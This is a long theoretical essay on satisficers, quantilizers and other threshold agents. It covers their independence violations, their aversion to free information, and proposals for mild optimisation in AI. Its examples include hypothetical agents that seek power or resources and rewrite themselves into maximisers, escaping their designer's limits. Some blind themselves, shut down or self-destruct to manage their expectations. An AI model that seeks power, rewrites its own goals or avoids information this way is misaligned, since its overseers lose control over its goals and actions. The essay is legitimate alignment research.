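Armstrong added a second criticism in 2015: a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. The definition doesn't limit it to the minimum required to reach its goal, though people imagine it behaving that way. He described an agent that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent could simply press the button, but it could also first turn itself into a maximiser or send out a helper to turn the universe into cream cheese. All of these plans meet the threshold, so the agent's preferences give it no reason to choose one over another.

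A maximiser can also face ties, as a commenter on the earlier essay pointed out, but it rarely finds two strategies exactly equal. A threshold agent with an easy target may be indifferent between an enormous number of acceptable strategies. Its tie-breaking, meaning whatever settles the choice between them, then determines most of what it does. Anyone who wants the agent to have a small impact has to build that into the tie-breaking.

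The simplest way to choose among acceptable options is at random. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show why this may not be neutral. In their example, Pac-Man can go one way and die, or go the other way and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximiser chooses death in two of the six possible orders. A satisficer with a threshold of 5 picks at random between the two acceptable endings. Death is acceptable in four of the six orders, and the satisficer then chooses it half the time. Averaged over the six orders, both agents die one time in three. They usually stay alive because two of the three endings require it. Turner and Tadepalli argue that many kinds of decision-maker, including satisficers, tend to keep their options open for this reason. If most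 ways to reach a target require an AI system to keep running or gain resources, a random choice among them will usually be one that does.

MIRI's announcement describes a different method, developed by the researcher Jessica Taylor. A "quantilizer" starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human would be likely to take, and picks at random from the top portion by expected utility, for example the best 10%. Its cutoff depends on the distribution, unlike a fixed threshold t. This method limits harm because, with a 10% cutoff, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as large. That limit is useful only if the original distribution has low expected harm, and Taylor found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

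Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, make an agent safer through how it chooses among acceptable options. Their agent has to keep the expected total of one or more measured quantities within an acceptable range, such as "at least e". Among the actions that allow this, it can favour those that have less variable results, are close to what a human would do, or avoid giving it the power to throw its surroundings into disorder. Dima and colleagues advise against simply maximising any of these criteria, because they want to avoid extreme optimisation. They suggest that the agent choose at random, with safer actions made more likely.

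### How threshold agents violate independence

The calculations from here on follow from the definitions of the two rules and do not come from a published study. They use the fact that the expected value of a mixture is the average of the expected values of its parts:

E(XpZ) = p × E(X) + (1 − p) × E(Z)

Suppose the threshold t is 10. A threshold agent is indifferent between a sure 10 and a sure 100 because both are acceptable. If a fair coin toss then decides whether the agent gets its chosen option or 0, the expected values fall to 5 and 50. Only the second is now acceptable, so the agent strictly prefers it. This violates the stronger version of independence, which requires an agent that is indifferent between two options to remain indifferent when both are mixed with the same third outcome in the same proportion.

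This happens because the options differ in slack, the amount by which an option's expected value exceeds the threshold. The sure 10 has a slack of 0 and the sure 100 has a slack of 90. Slack doesn't matter to the agent when both options are acceptable on their own, but when a risk of cancellation lowers the expected value, an option needs slack to still meet the threshold.

The strict version of independence fails as well. The agent prefers a sure 12 to a sure 2, since only the 12 is acceptable. If the choice is instead between a half chance of 12 and a half chance of 2, with 100 otherwise, the expected values are 56 and 51. The agent is now indifferent, because the chance of 100 raises even the worse option above the threshold.

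| Options being compared, with t = 10 | Expected values | Two-class rule | Capped-expectation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 10 or sure 100 | 10 and 100 | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| The same, each mixed half-and-half with 0 | 5 and 50 | Prefers the second | Prefers the second |
| Sure 12 or sure 2 | 12 and 2 | Prefers the first | Prefers the first |
| The same, each mixed half-and-half with 100 | 56 and 51 | Indifferent | Indifferent |
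| Sure 2 or sure 8 | 2 and 8 | Indifferent | Prefers the second |
| The same, each mixed half-and-half with 14 | 8 and 11 | Prefers the second | Prefers the second |

The last two rows show a further violation that only the two-class agent commits. It treats 2 and 8 as equally bad, but when each is mixed with 14, it prefers the mixture containing 8 because only that one is above the threshold. The capped-expectation agent behaves exactly like an expected utility maximiser as long as every lottery it considers has an expected value of at most t. Setting t high enough therefore removes its violations, but also removes the limit on its goal that was supposed to make it safe.

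The same violations occur with any two acceptable lotteries X and Y, where Y has the higher expected value, and any unacceptable lottery Z. The mixture of X and Z falls below the threshold when p is less than (t − E(Z)) / (E(X) − E(Z)), and the capped-expectation agent then strictly prefers the mixture of Y and Z. The two-class agent does so only if the mixture of Y and Z meets the threshold, which requires p to be at least (t − E(Z)) / (E(Y) − E(Z)). With expected values of 12, 20 and 0 for X, Y and Z, the first limit is 5/6 and the second is 1/2. The capped-expectation agent therefore violates independence at every p below 5/6, and the two-class agent at every p from 1/2 up to 5/6.

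### Why strict preferences never reverse

Wakker's proof requires an agent that strictly prefers X to Y but strictly prefers YpZ to XpZ. A short proof shows that neither kind of threshold agent has both preferences.

1. Suppose the agent strictly prefers X to Y. Then X has the higher score.
2. Under both rules, raising a lottery's expected value never lowers its score. X can therefore have the higher score only if E(X) > E(Y).
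3. For any Z and any p between 0 and 1, E(XpZ) − E(YpZ) = p × (E(X) − E(Y)). This is greater than 0, so XpZ has the higher expected value.
4. By the fact used in step 2, XpZ has a score at least as high as that of YpZ. The agent therefore doesn't strictly prefer YpZ.

The same proof works for any agent whose score depends only on expected value and never falls as expected value rises. Mixing with a third lottery can turn indifference into a strict preference, or a strict preference into indifference, but it can't reverse a strict preference. The cautious agent's preferences can reverse because she doesn't rank lotteries by expected value.

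The proof covers the agent's preferences but not how it breaks ties, and some tie-breaking rules make its choices reverse. Suppose a threshold agent always takes the acceptable option with the lowest expected value, which is one reading of "the minimum required". With t = 10, it picks a sure 12 over a sure 20. If each is mixed half-and-half with 0, the expected values are 6 and 10, and the agent must take the second because only that one meets the threshold. An observer who inferred its preferences from its choices would see the reversal that Wakker's proof requires. If the agent instead broke every tie in favour of the higher expected value, it would act just like a maximiser, and its choices would satisfy independence.

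### Continuity at the threshold

Wakker remarked that strict reversals can model any violation of independence. Ye handles violations that involve indifference by making one of the lotteries slightly worse. This requires continuous preferences and an agent that minds the small loss.

The two-class agent lacks the continuity that Wakker assumes. His version, which comes from Jensen, requires that the better of two lotteries stay better when it is mixed with a small enough chance of something bad. The two-class agent with t = 10 prefers a sure 10 to a sure 2. But if the 10 comes with any chance of getting 0 instead, even one in a million, its expected value falls below 10 and the agent is indifferent between it and the sure 2. This failure occurs only when the better lottery's expected value is exactly t. A sure 10.5, for example, remains acceptable as long as the added chance of 0 is at most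 1 in 21.

Whether the two-class agent counts as continuous depends on the definition of continuity. Ozbek (2023), in *Expected utility, independence, and continuity*, compares several. The Archimedean version, which Gustafsson uses, applies only to three lotteries that the agent ranks strictly. A two-class agent has only two ranks, so it satisfies this condition trivially. It fails a stronger condition, mixture continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in preference as probabilities change. For example, if a lottery pays either 20 or 0 and the chance of 20 rises from 0 to 1, the agent rates the lottery no better than a sure 2 until the chance reaches 1/2, and strictly prefers the lottery from then on.

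This jump can make Ye's method fail at the first step. The two-class agent is indifferent between a sure 10 and a sure 20. But if each is mixed half-and-half with 0, the mixtures have expected values of 5 and 10, and the agent prefers the second. If we reduce the 20 by any amount, the second mixture also fails and the preference disappears. If we use a sure 100 instead of the 20, the preference survives a small reduction, because the mixture has an expected value of 50. But then the method fails at the next step. The agent is indifferent between 99 and 100, so it still doesn't strictly prefer the sure 10 to the 99.

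The capped-expectation agent has only the second problem. Its score changes continuously with the probabilities, so it satisfies both Jensen's condition and mixture continuity. To make it strictly prefer the sure 10, we would have to reduce the 100 to less than 10. A half-and-half mixture of the reduced lottery with 0 would then have an expected value below 5, so the agent would no longer prefer that mixture. The agent's indifference above the threshold prevents the strict reversal.

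Ozbek also describes a 1953 theorem by Herstein and Milnor that explains why this agent must violate independence even though its preferences are continuous. They proved that an agent with complete, transitive and mixture-continuous preferences maximises expected utility if and only if, whenever it is indifferent between two lotteries, it remains indifferent after each is mixed half-and-half with the same third lottery. The capped-expectation agent meets the first three conditions but doesn't maximise expected utility, so it must violate the half-and-half condition, as it does with the sure 10 and the sure 100.

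The capped-expectation agent is therefore a counterexample to Wakker's remark that every violation can be modelled with strict preferences. It is complete, transitive and continuous in his sense, and it violates independence, but no choice of X, Y, Z and p produces a strict reversal. The two-class agent never strictly reverses either, but it also fails to meet Wakker's continuity assumptions. His argument still holds for agents whose strict preferences do reverse, but his theorem, which he stated for every violation of independence, does not carry over to threshold agents. We have to work out from these agents' own rules whether they ever have reason to refuse free information.

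### Upper limits and several thresholds

The result applies to agents with a single minimum threshold. Many proposals for limited goals have more structure, and strict reversals then occur again. Dima and colleagues give the example of an agent that should buy exactly ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each, where the quantities are expected totals. Suppose apples cost 50 cents. Buying ten is acceptable and buying twenty is not, so an agent that ranks plans only by whether they are acceptable prefers to buy ten. If there is an even chance that the shop will be closed, the plans yield five and ten apples on average, so the agent prefers the plan to buy twenty.

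An agent can violate independence without having upper limits. Suppose an agent cares about two quantities and requires an expected value of at least 10 for each. This resembles Simon's approach, except that the minimums apply to averages. X provides 10 of both, Y provides 30 of the first and none of the second, and Z provides none of the first and 30 of the second. The agent prefers X to Y because only X meets both minimums. A half-and-half mixture of X and Z averages 5 of the first and 20 of the second, which fails, while the same mixture of Y and Z averages 15 of each, which passes, so the agent prefers the mixture containing Y.

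A reply in the comments on Armstrong's essay suggests that an agent with several thresholds is equivalent to an agent with one. It takes the amount by which each quantity exceeds its minimum, keeps the smaller of the two, and requires the expected value of that number to be above 0. The proof would then apply, but to a different agent. In the mixture of Y and Z, one quantity is 10 short however the coin lands, so the combined number is always −10 and the new agent would reject the mixture, even though each quantity averages 15.

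Wakker's argument therefore applies directly to agents with upper limits or several thresholds, as long as they judge their remaining options by the same standard after every piece of news. The agent that Dima and colleagues designed instead remembers its original requirement and adjusts its acceptable range at each step, so that the requirement still holds on average over everything that might have happened.

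## When free information harms a threshold agent

In the discussion under *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a commenter called BruceyB gave an example of a threshold agent that does worse because it learns something before it chooses. Sally wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips. She is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10.

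Before the toss, the plan to hold out for 10 has an expected value of 1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 10 = 9, which meets her threshold. The plan to accept 9 has an expected value of only 8.5, so she strictly prefers to hold out. But once she has won, she can no longer end up with 8, and both prizes meet the threshold. BruceyB assumes that she then accepts the 9. She can foresee this before the toss, so she expects 8.5 from the game.

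BruceyB concluded that Sally would rewrite herself as a maximiser, who would hold out for the 10. With the same numbers, Sally also has a reason to avoid information. Suppose the host lets her name her prize before she hears how the coin landed. She names the 10 and expects 9 paperclips. If she hears the result first, she expects 8.5, so she would rather not hear it.

Sally's violation of independence is the kind that Wakker set aside as "analogous" to a strict reversal. She is indifferent between 9 and 10, but not once each is mixed with 8. Unlike in a strict reversal, her refusal depends on what she does when she is indifferent. If she takes the 10 with probability q after winning, she expects 8.5 + q/2 from hearing the result. This is below 9 unless q is 1, so she refuses to hear the result if there is any chance that she would settle for 9.

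Another commenter objected that Sally turns into a different agent halfway through the game, because she cares about her expected total before the toss but afterwards acts as if paperclips beyond the ninth had no value. An agent that gave them no value would expect 8.5 from either plan and would have no reason to avoid the news. But Sally checks both times whether her expected number of paperclips is at least 9. Her answer changes because she has to count the chance of getting only 8 before the toss, and that chance is gone once she has won.

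The example and the calculations below make three assumptions. First, the agent judges a plan in advance by the expected value of everything it might lead to. Second, after the news, it reapplies the same threshold t to whatever is still possible. Third, it can predict how it will break ties, at least as a probability. Except for Sally's game, the calculations for threshold agents in this section follow from the definitions of the two rules and do not come from a published study.

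Applying t afresh is a form of consequentialism, but it differs from satisficing as Herbert Simon introduced it. In a 1955 passage quoted in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021), Simon supposed that people raise their standard when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower it when they are hard to find. If Sally did this, she might raise her target to 10 after winning the toss. A fixed threshold can cause harm after either good or bad news because it does not adjust.

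### Settling for less after good news

Suppose t = 10 and the agent chooses between X and Y without knowing which of two equally likely states holds.

| | Good state | Bad state | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 5 | 52.5 |
| Y | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

Without information, only X is acceptable. If the agent learns that the state is bad, it gets 5 whatever it does. If it learns that the state is good, both options are acceptable and it may take Y. An agent that expects to take Y in that case therefore expects only 7.5 from learning the state. This is below the threshold, so under both the two-class rule and the capped-expectation rule, the agent strictly prefers not to know.

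The agent gets 5 in the bad state, so it has to average 15 in the good state to reach 10 overall. But once it knows the state is good, its rule requires only 10. If it picks X with probability q when it is indifferent, it averages 10 + 90q after good news, which reaches 15 when q is 1/18. It therefore refuses the news only if q is less than 1/18.

An agent that tosses a coin between X and Y is willing to learn the state, since it expects 30 overall. But random choice protects it less when it has more options. Suppose nineteen options are acceptable after good news, one paying 100 and the others 10. An agent that picks one at random averages about 14.7 in the good state, which is slightly too little, so it refuses to learn the state. An agent built to do the minimum required would always take Y, and would refuse even with only two options.

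This kind of harm needs some possible signal after which no option is acceptable. If every signal leaves the agent at least one acceptable option, it will always choose an option worth at least t, and an average of numbers that are all at least t is itself at least t. The news then can't take the agent below its threshold, however it breaks ties. More generally, suppose bad news has probability b and leaves the agent with an expected value of B, which is less than t. To reach t overall, the agent must average at least

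t + b × (t − B) / (1 − b)

after good news. This comes to 15 in the example above. For Sally it comes to 10, which is why only the larger prize is enough.

### The price of ignorance

Now suppose that someone will reveal the state unless the agent pays. An agent that expects to take Y after good news would rather pay than learn the state, as long as X still meets the threshold after the payment. X, its best option, has an expected value of 52.5, which is 42.5 above the threshold. The agent would therefore pay up to 42.5, about four fifths of X's expected value, to avoid free information.

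The two-class agent would pay at most 42.5 to avoid listening, because beyond that both paying and listening are unacceptable and it is indifferent between them. The capped-expectation agent still prefers a higher expected value below the threshold, so it would pay anything less than 45, the difference between 52.5 and 7.5.

The most the two-class agent would pay to avoid the news equals its slack, however small the shortfall it avoids. If Y yielded 14 in the good state, listening would be worth 9.5, which is 0.5 short of the threshold, and the agent would still pay 42.5. Sally's best plan has no slack, so under the two-class rule she wants to avoid the news but would pay nothing to do so, since any payment would also take her below 9. Under the capped-expectation rule, she would pay any amount less than 0.5.

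The agent doesn't care how much it pays, as long as the payment stays within its slack. Paying 1 and paying 42 both leave it with an acceptable lottery, so it has no reason to bargain. If it would pick X often enough to make listening acceptable, it no longer strictly prefers to pay for ignorance, but it doesn't object to paying either. Its tie-breaking could then lead it to pay for ignorance without benefiting from it.

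### Giving up after bad news

The two-class agent has a further problem, because it is also indifferent among options that are all below t. Keep t = 10 and two equally likely states, but change the payoffs:

| | Good state | Bad state | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 8 | 19 |
| Y | 30 | −100 | −35 |

Without information, the agent takes X, because the other option's loss of 100 in the bad state would pull the average far below 10. If it learns that the state is good, it gets 30 either way. If it learns that the state is bad, neither 8 nor −100 meets the threshold, so it no longer has a reason to prefer the 8.

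If it picks X with probability q after bad news, it expects −35 + 54q from listening, which reaches 10 only when q is at least 5/6. An agent that tosses a coin between the options expects −8, so it refuses the information and would pay up to 9 to avoid it. A random choice isn't good enough here because one of the options is so bad, although it was good enough after good news, when the agent had only two options.

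The capped-expectation agent does not have this problem. It prefers 8 to −100 even though both are below the threshold, so it takes X after bad news, expects 19 overall and is indifferent to learning the state. Free information can harm it only by leading it to settle for less after good news.

A capped-expectation agent can still be more averse to information than a two-class agent. Suppose Sally gets 6 instead of 8 if she loses the toss. Holding out for the 10 now gives her an expected 8, and accepting the 9 gives her 7.5. Both are below her threshold, so a two-class Sally fails either way and is indifferent to hearing the result. A capped-expectation Sally still prefers 8 to 7.5, so she would rather choose without hearing the result if hearing it might lead her to accept the 9.

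### Perfect information can be the most harmful

In both examples, the agent refuses perfect information, because learning the state would tell it what each option pays. The cautious agent who squares probabilities never has reason to refuse perfect information, because she satisfies Schlee's dominance axiom. This axiom says that replacing the prizes in a lottery with prizes at least as good never makes the lottery worse. Threshold agents violate it. By the agent's own ranking of sure prizes, 10 is as good as 100, so changing the 100 in X to 10 should not make the lottery worse. But this change turns the first X into the first Y, which the agent rejects. Similarly, the two-class agent ranks a sure −100 as equal to a sure 8, but replacing one with the other makes its lottery unacceptable.

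An unreliable signal may not harm these agents. Suppose that, in the first example, Y pays 12 instead of 10 in the good state, and that the agent receives a report of the state that is correct with some fixed probability. The table shows the lowest expected value the agent could end up with, given the choices its rule allows after each report.

| Reliability of the report | Two-class agent | Capped-expectation agent |
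|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 80% | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 10.7 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

If the report is 60% accurate, Y is worth only 9.2 even after good news, so the agent takes X either way. If the report is 80% accurate, Y is worth 10.6 after good news, and the agent may settle for it. After bad news, the agent has to take X, which is still worth 24 because the report may be wrong. The overall expected value can then fall from 52.5 to 17.3, which the agent still finds acceptable.

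If the report is 95% reliable, X is worth 9.75 after bad news, so no option is acceptable. The two-class agent may then take Y, which leaves it with 8.5 overall. The capped-expectation agent still takes X and stays just above the threshold until the reliability reaches about 97%. Better information harmed the cautious agent less once the geologist was right 80% of the time. Bad news harms threshold agents, by contrast, only when it is reliable enough to leave no acceptable option.

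### Why the rule never requires refusal

In all these cases, the agent refuses because it predicts that it will break ties badly. The two threshold rules themselves never require refusal:

1. Under both rules, raising an option's expected value never lowers its score. After any signal, the option with the highest expected value therefore has a score at least as high as any other, so the agent may choose it.
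2. By Good's theorem, choosing that option after every signal gives an overall expected value at least as high as the best option without information.
3. This plan therefore scores at least as well as choosing without information. An agent that predicts it will follow the plan has no reason to refuse.

In a later essay, *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong uses the first step to explain why satisficers can become maximisers but not the other way round. The essay describes a satisficer as applying a step function to expected utility, which is 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it. Because this function never decreases, a satisficer may choose whatever a maximiser would. A threshold agent can therefore always use information as well as a maximiser would.

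This result is weaker than Wakker's. Wakker's agent strictly prefers X after the news, so anyone who knows her preferences can predict that she will take X and will therefore refuse the news. To predict whether a threshold agent will refuse, one also has to know how it breaks ties. In the first example, listening may be worth anything from 7.5 to 52.5, depending on the tie-breaking rule. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* similarly argues that decision rules that only narrow the options down to a set need a further convention for choosing from that set before information has a single value. Tie-breaking doesn't matter for an expected utility maximiser, because tied options have the same expected value, but a threshold agent's tied options may be worth 10 and 100.

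Bradley and Steele's permissive rule for unknown probabilities never requires an agent to refuse free information either, but their agent doesn't know what it will choose. A threshold agent that can predict it would choose badly after learning the information strictly prefers not to learn it.

The proof fails if the threshold agent also has an upper limit. Suppose it accepts only expected values between 4 and 6, and the two states are again equally likely. X yields 10 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, while Y yields 5 and 0. Without information, the agent has to take X, which has an expected value of 5, because Y's is only 2.5. If it learns that the state is good, X exceeds the upper limit and it has to take Y. Learning the state therefore lowers its expected value to 2.5, however it breaks ties, so under its rule it must refuse the information.

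Armstrong's *not all non maximisers become maximisers*, also from 2017, notes that an agent like this "might prefer not to know the information" if it cannot modify itself, depending partly on how it breaks ties. *Agents that don't become maximisers* adds that such an agent may even benefit from forgetting what its actions are worth, so that it later chooses between them at random.

### Thresholds combined with a second goal

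If an agent breaks ties using a second goal, such as using few resources, the harm can become certain. Suppose Y uses fewer resources than X in the first example. An agent that always takes the acceptable option that uses the fewest resources will then take Y every time it gets good news, so it has to refuse the information. A designer might choose this kind of tie-breaking to keep an agent's impact small.

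*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) discusses a similar case from planning under constraints, an example by Moshe Haviv. A decision maker wants to earn as much as possible, but the expected share of time she spends in bad states must be at most 12.5%. She has a 50% chance of landing on a path where she spends 20% of the time in bad states and earns nothing. Otherwise, she chooses between a path that pays $20 a step, with 10% of the time in bad states, and a safer path that pays $10.

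In advance, she must plan to take the safer path, since the other would give her an average of 15%. But once she knows she has avoided the worst path, the other path's 10% is below the limit. If she applies the limit afresh, she takes the $20 and breaks her original constraint. Haviv thought taking the $20 was sensible at that point and blamed the form of the constraint. Chong and colleagues show that her original plan stays optimal if the limit then tightens to 5%, because she has already used part of her allowance by risking the worst path. But they find Haviv's concern legitimate and suggest limiting only what her decision can still affect. She would then plan from the start to take the $20.

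Operations researchers had found much earlier that information can have negative value in problems where a plan must satisfy a constraint with at least a given probability. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which sample information has a negative value and perfect information has an even lower one.

Suppose a supplier wants to spend as little as possible but must meet demand with a probability of at least 90%. Demand is 10 units with probability 0.9 and 100 units with probability 0.1, and each unit costs 1. Without information, she orders 10 and accepts a 10% chance of falling short. If she learns the demand first and then applies the 90% requirement again, she has to order 100 whenever demand is high, and her average cost rises from 10 to 19. Even a warning that catches only half the cases of high demand, with no false alarms, raises her average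 cost from 10 to 14.5. She has to order 100 after a warning, but can still order 10 without one because the chance of high demand is then about 5%.

The supplier's requirement becomes stricter after bad news, not looser, because she can no longer count the likely successes in other cases towards her 90%. She meets demand more often with the information, but doing better than 90% has no value under her rule.

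*A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975) separated the two parts of the puzzle. Perfect information and sample information both have negative value, and perfect information is worth less than a sample. A decade later, R. Jagannathan showed that the puzzle disappears if the decision maker has a utility function. LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, replied that Jagannathan's problem was not equivalent to the original one, so it could not refute Blau's example. *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) then used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within this framework.

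LaValle's answer also applies to the suggestion that a satisficer is really a maximiser with a capped utility. Such a maximiser never refuses free information, but it ranks lotteries differently from Sally, so its behaviour can't explain away her refusal.

### When information is worth nothing

An agent that can already reach its threshold has the highest score its rule can give. Information can't raise that score and may lower it, no matter how much the same information would help a maximiser.

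The investor's oil well shows how the value of information depends on the agent's threshold. Buying the share pays 10 or −6 with equal probability, so it has an expected value of 2, and a perfectly reliable survey raises this to 5. A threshold agent whose threshold is 2 or less can already reach it by buying without the survey, so the survey is worth 0 to this agent, although a maximiser would value it at 3.

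With a threshold of 4, buying blind no longer meets the threshold. The capped-expectation agent now wants the survey, because it would buy if there is oil and stay out if the well is dry, for an expected value of 5. The two-class agent might not want the survey, because it finds −6 and 0 equally unacceptable and so might buy even if the well is dry. With the survey, it reaches the threshold only if it would stay out of a dry well at least two-thirds of the time. If the threshold is 5 or more, the capped-expectation agent values the survey at 3, as a maximiser does.

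Threshold agents are attractive partly because of this lack of interest in information. Armstrong's example of an agent with no reason to keep counting its paperclips depends on it. But an agent that gains nothing from information also has no benefit to weigh against the harm information might do. A maximiser would accept a small risk of misusing a valuable survey, whereas a threshold agent that can already reach t will refuse any signal it expects to take it below t.

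### A rule that expected value must never fall below the threshold

In the discussion under *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, one commenter argued that a satisficer should prefer a sure 20 paperclips to a 90% chance of an astronomical number, because the gamble might later turn out to have failed. The reply was that a satisficer only has to take an action that meets the threshold now, and has no reason to care whether its expected value will still be high enough later.

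One could add that requirement and forbid the agent from ever letting its expected value fall below t. According to the same discussion, the agent would then "simply blind itself or turn itself off" once it reached the threshold, so that no new information could lower its expected value.

Armstrong's agent has a threshold of 9 and is 90% sure that it has built ten paperclips. Suppose that otherwise it has built none, so it expects exactly 9. If it counts them, its expected number has a 90% chance of rising to 10 and a 10% chance of falling to 0. The average is still 9, so an ordinary threshold agent is indifferent to counting. The stricter rule forbids counting because of the 10% chance of falling below the threshold. This refusal doesn't depend on tie-breaking, since the agent has nothing left to choose after the count.

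An agent that expects exactly 9 paperclips has to avoid all informative news about how many it has. Its present expectation is the average of its possible later expectations, so any news that could raise its expectation could also lower it below 9. An agent that expects more than 9 can accept weak evidence. Suppose it is 90% sure that it has built twenty paperclips, and otherwise it has built none, so it expects 18. A report of no paperclips from a camera that is right 80% of the time would lower its expectation to about 13.8, so the agent can look. The same report from a camera that is right 95% of the time would lower its expectation to about 6.4, so the agent has to avoid looking.

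The agent may still be able to count if it can act on the result. Suppose its box holds ten paperclips with probability 0.9 and is otherwise empty. If the agent finds the box empty, it can build another batch of ten, which succeeds with probability 0.9. It would then expect 9 paperclips even after the worst possible count, so the rule allows it to look. Counting raises its overall expectation from 9 to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9. If the second batch would succeed only 80% of the time, the agent would expect 8 paperclips after finding an empty box, and the rule would again forbid counting, even though counting would raise the overall expectation to 9.8. An ordinary threshold agent would be willing to count in either case.

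The stricter rule prevents both harms described above because the agent accepts only signals that will always leave it an acceptable option. If it finds the box empty and can still reach 9 by rebuilding, it must rebuild. But the rule works by making the agent refuse any news that might leave it without an acceptable option, including news that would help it. The agent also has a reason to secure a way of repairing bad results before it looks for them.

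This refusal has little bearing on Wakker's argument. The rule concerns the agent's own future expectations, so the agent tries to avoid learning that the box is empty as an end in itself, as a person might avoid a frightening diagnosis. The count is therefore not free information in the sense the argument requires, even though it requires no resources and changes neither the number of paperclips nor what the agent can do about it.

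An agent that must keep its expectations within a range, rather than above a minimum, has similar reasons to manage what it learns. A commenter on *Agents that don't become maximisers* suggested that such an agent might arrange for its expected value to be in the range if it destroyed itself, and then destroy itself, though the commenter wondered whether this might be desirable in an AI meant to limit itself. Another comment describes an agent that wants its confidence in some claim to be between 0.4 and 0.6, and has a videotape that would settle whether the claim is true. If its confidence is already in the range, it should not watch the tape. If its confidence is 0.3, it could ask someone unreliable to watch the tape and describe it vaguely. A suitably vague description would raise its confidence to 0.4 three times in four and lower it to 0 otherwise, but if the agent watched the tape,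 its confidence would never end up in the range.

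## Changes to the agent that make information harmless

Sally avoids hearing the coin toss because she expects to settle for 9 paperclips if she hears that she won, although she would need the 10 to make up for the risk of getting only 8. Her designer could prevent this by changing how she breaks ties, letting her rewrite her own decision rule, changing how she values paperclips, or adjusting her target when news arrives. The calculations applying these changes to Sally and the other threshold agents follow from the definitions, not from a published study.

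### Breaking ties towards higher expected value

If the agent always breaks ties in favour of the option with the highest expected value, Sally holds out for the 10 paperclips after winning, and she expects 9 whether or not she hears the result first. Good's theorem then applies to the agent, so free information never harms it.

The drawback is that the agent acts just like a maximiser, so its threshold no longer limits what it does, and Armstrong's paperclip agent would never stop building.

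A weaker tendency to take the larger prize is enough in some games but not all. When the agent had to choose between 100 and 10 after good news, for example, it only needed to take the 100 one time in 18. But Sally has to take the larger prize every time, and one can build a game like hers for any two acceptable options with different expected values. If the higher value is y, the agent has an even chance of having to choose between the two options, and otherwise receives 2t − y, which is less than t. Choosing y in advance gives it exactly t on average. If it would ever settle for the lower option after the news, it expects less than t from listening, so it refuses. An agent that chooses at random among acceptable options, like the satisficer that Turner and Tadepalli model, will therefore refuse free information in some game. As long as tie-breaking depends only on what can still happen,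 the agent will accept free information in every game only if it maximises.

### Letting the agent rewrite itself

Armstrong warned that an agent able to change its own code might turn itself into a maximiser. Sally strictly prefers becoming a maximiser to staying as she is, because she can then listen safely. She has to rewrite herself before she hears the result, because once she has won, both prizes meet her threshold and she has no reason to change.

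Sally's game also helps explain a disagreement about how unstable satisficers are. *Mild optimization*, an entry in the AI alignment reference Arbital, describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, meaning that a satisficer can approve of its own way of choosing but also approves of others, including maximising. In *not all non maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong denies that satisficers are even reflectively consistent, because they sometimes prefer to become maximisers. This can happen to an agent that, like Sally, reapplies a fixed threshold and foresees its own choices. Arbital's description fits situations in which every possible signal leaves the agent an acceptable option, because the agent then has no need to change.

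Sally could solve her problem either by becoming a maximiser or by adding a rule that makes her refuse the 9 in this one game and keeping her threshold for everything else. Either change gives her an expected 9 paperclips, so her preferences don't determine which one she makes. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* suggests a reason to expect her to become a maximiser. An agent with limited reasoning power may be unsure whether it can work out all the right strategies in advance, and becoming a maximiser would be a useful precaution.

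A commenter on that essay asked why Sally needs to rewrite herself, since she could choose a whole strategy before the toss and follow it, as a resolute agent would. Armstrong concluded that such a satisficer would behave like a maximiser in many situations. Another commenter replied that the satisficer would stay closer to the original agent, because it could still apply its old tie-breaking rule whenever several strategies met the threshold. I think the reply is right. Only one of Sally's strategies reaches her threshold of 9, but an agent that can take the 100 with any probability from 1/18 to 1 has many acceptable strategies.

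If Sally does become a maximiser, she remains one after the game, and her designer loses the limited goal without having decided to give it up. Forbidding her to edit her own code would not fully prevent this, because she could build a separate maximiser. According to Arbital, it is also hard to say what such a ban should cover. Even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a particular state, and many devices fall between a thermostat and a complete agent.

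### Capping the utility of outcomes

A designer could instead make Sally an expected utility maximiser who counts any number of paperclips above nine as nine. She would then satisfy independence and have no reason to avoid the result, since her expected utility would be 8.5 whatever she did.

This removes her aversion to the news, but she can still suffer the shortfall she was avoiding. She may now name the 9 even if she never hears how the coin landed, which leaves her with 8.5 paperclips on average. A cap therefore suits a designer who wants each outcome, rather than the average, to be good enough.

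A capped agent also never finishes its task. Arbital gives the example of an AI system whose utility is 1 if at least one car has been painted pink and 0 otherwise. Painting more cars doesn't raise its utility directly, but the system prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance. If using more energy always makes success a little more likely, the agent has reason to use all the energy it can get.

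The same thing happens if the agent that is 90% sure of its ten paperclips has its utility capped at 9. Its expected utility is 8.1 if it doesn't count them. If it counts them and, when there are none, makes another batch with a 90% chance of success, its expected utility rises to 8.91. Another round of counting and rebuilding raises this to 8.991. Each round adds a tenth as much as the one before, but the gain never reaches zero. Armstrong's threshold agent, however, has no reason to start counting.

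The designer could let the agent stop once its expected capped utility is high enough. Arbital describes an AI system that is allowed to follow any policy with at least a 0.95 chance of producing a pink car. This agent may stop early, but it may also take extreme measures, since a policy with a 0.99999999 chance is acceptable too.

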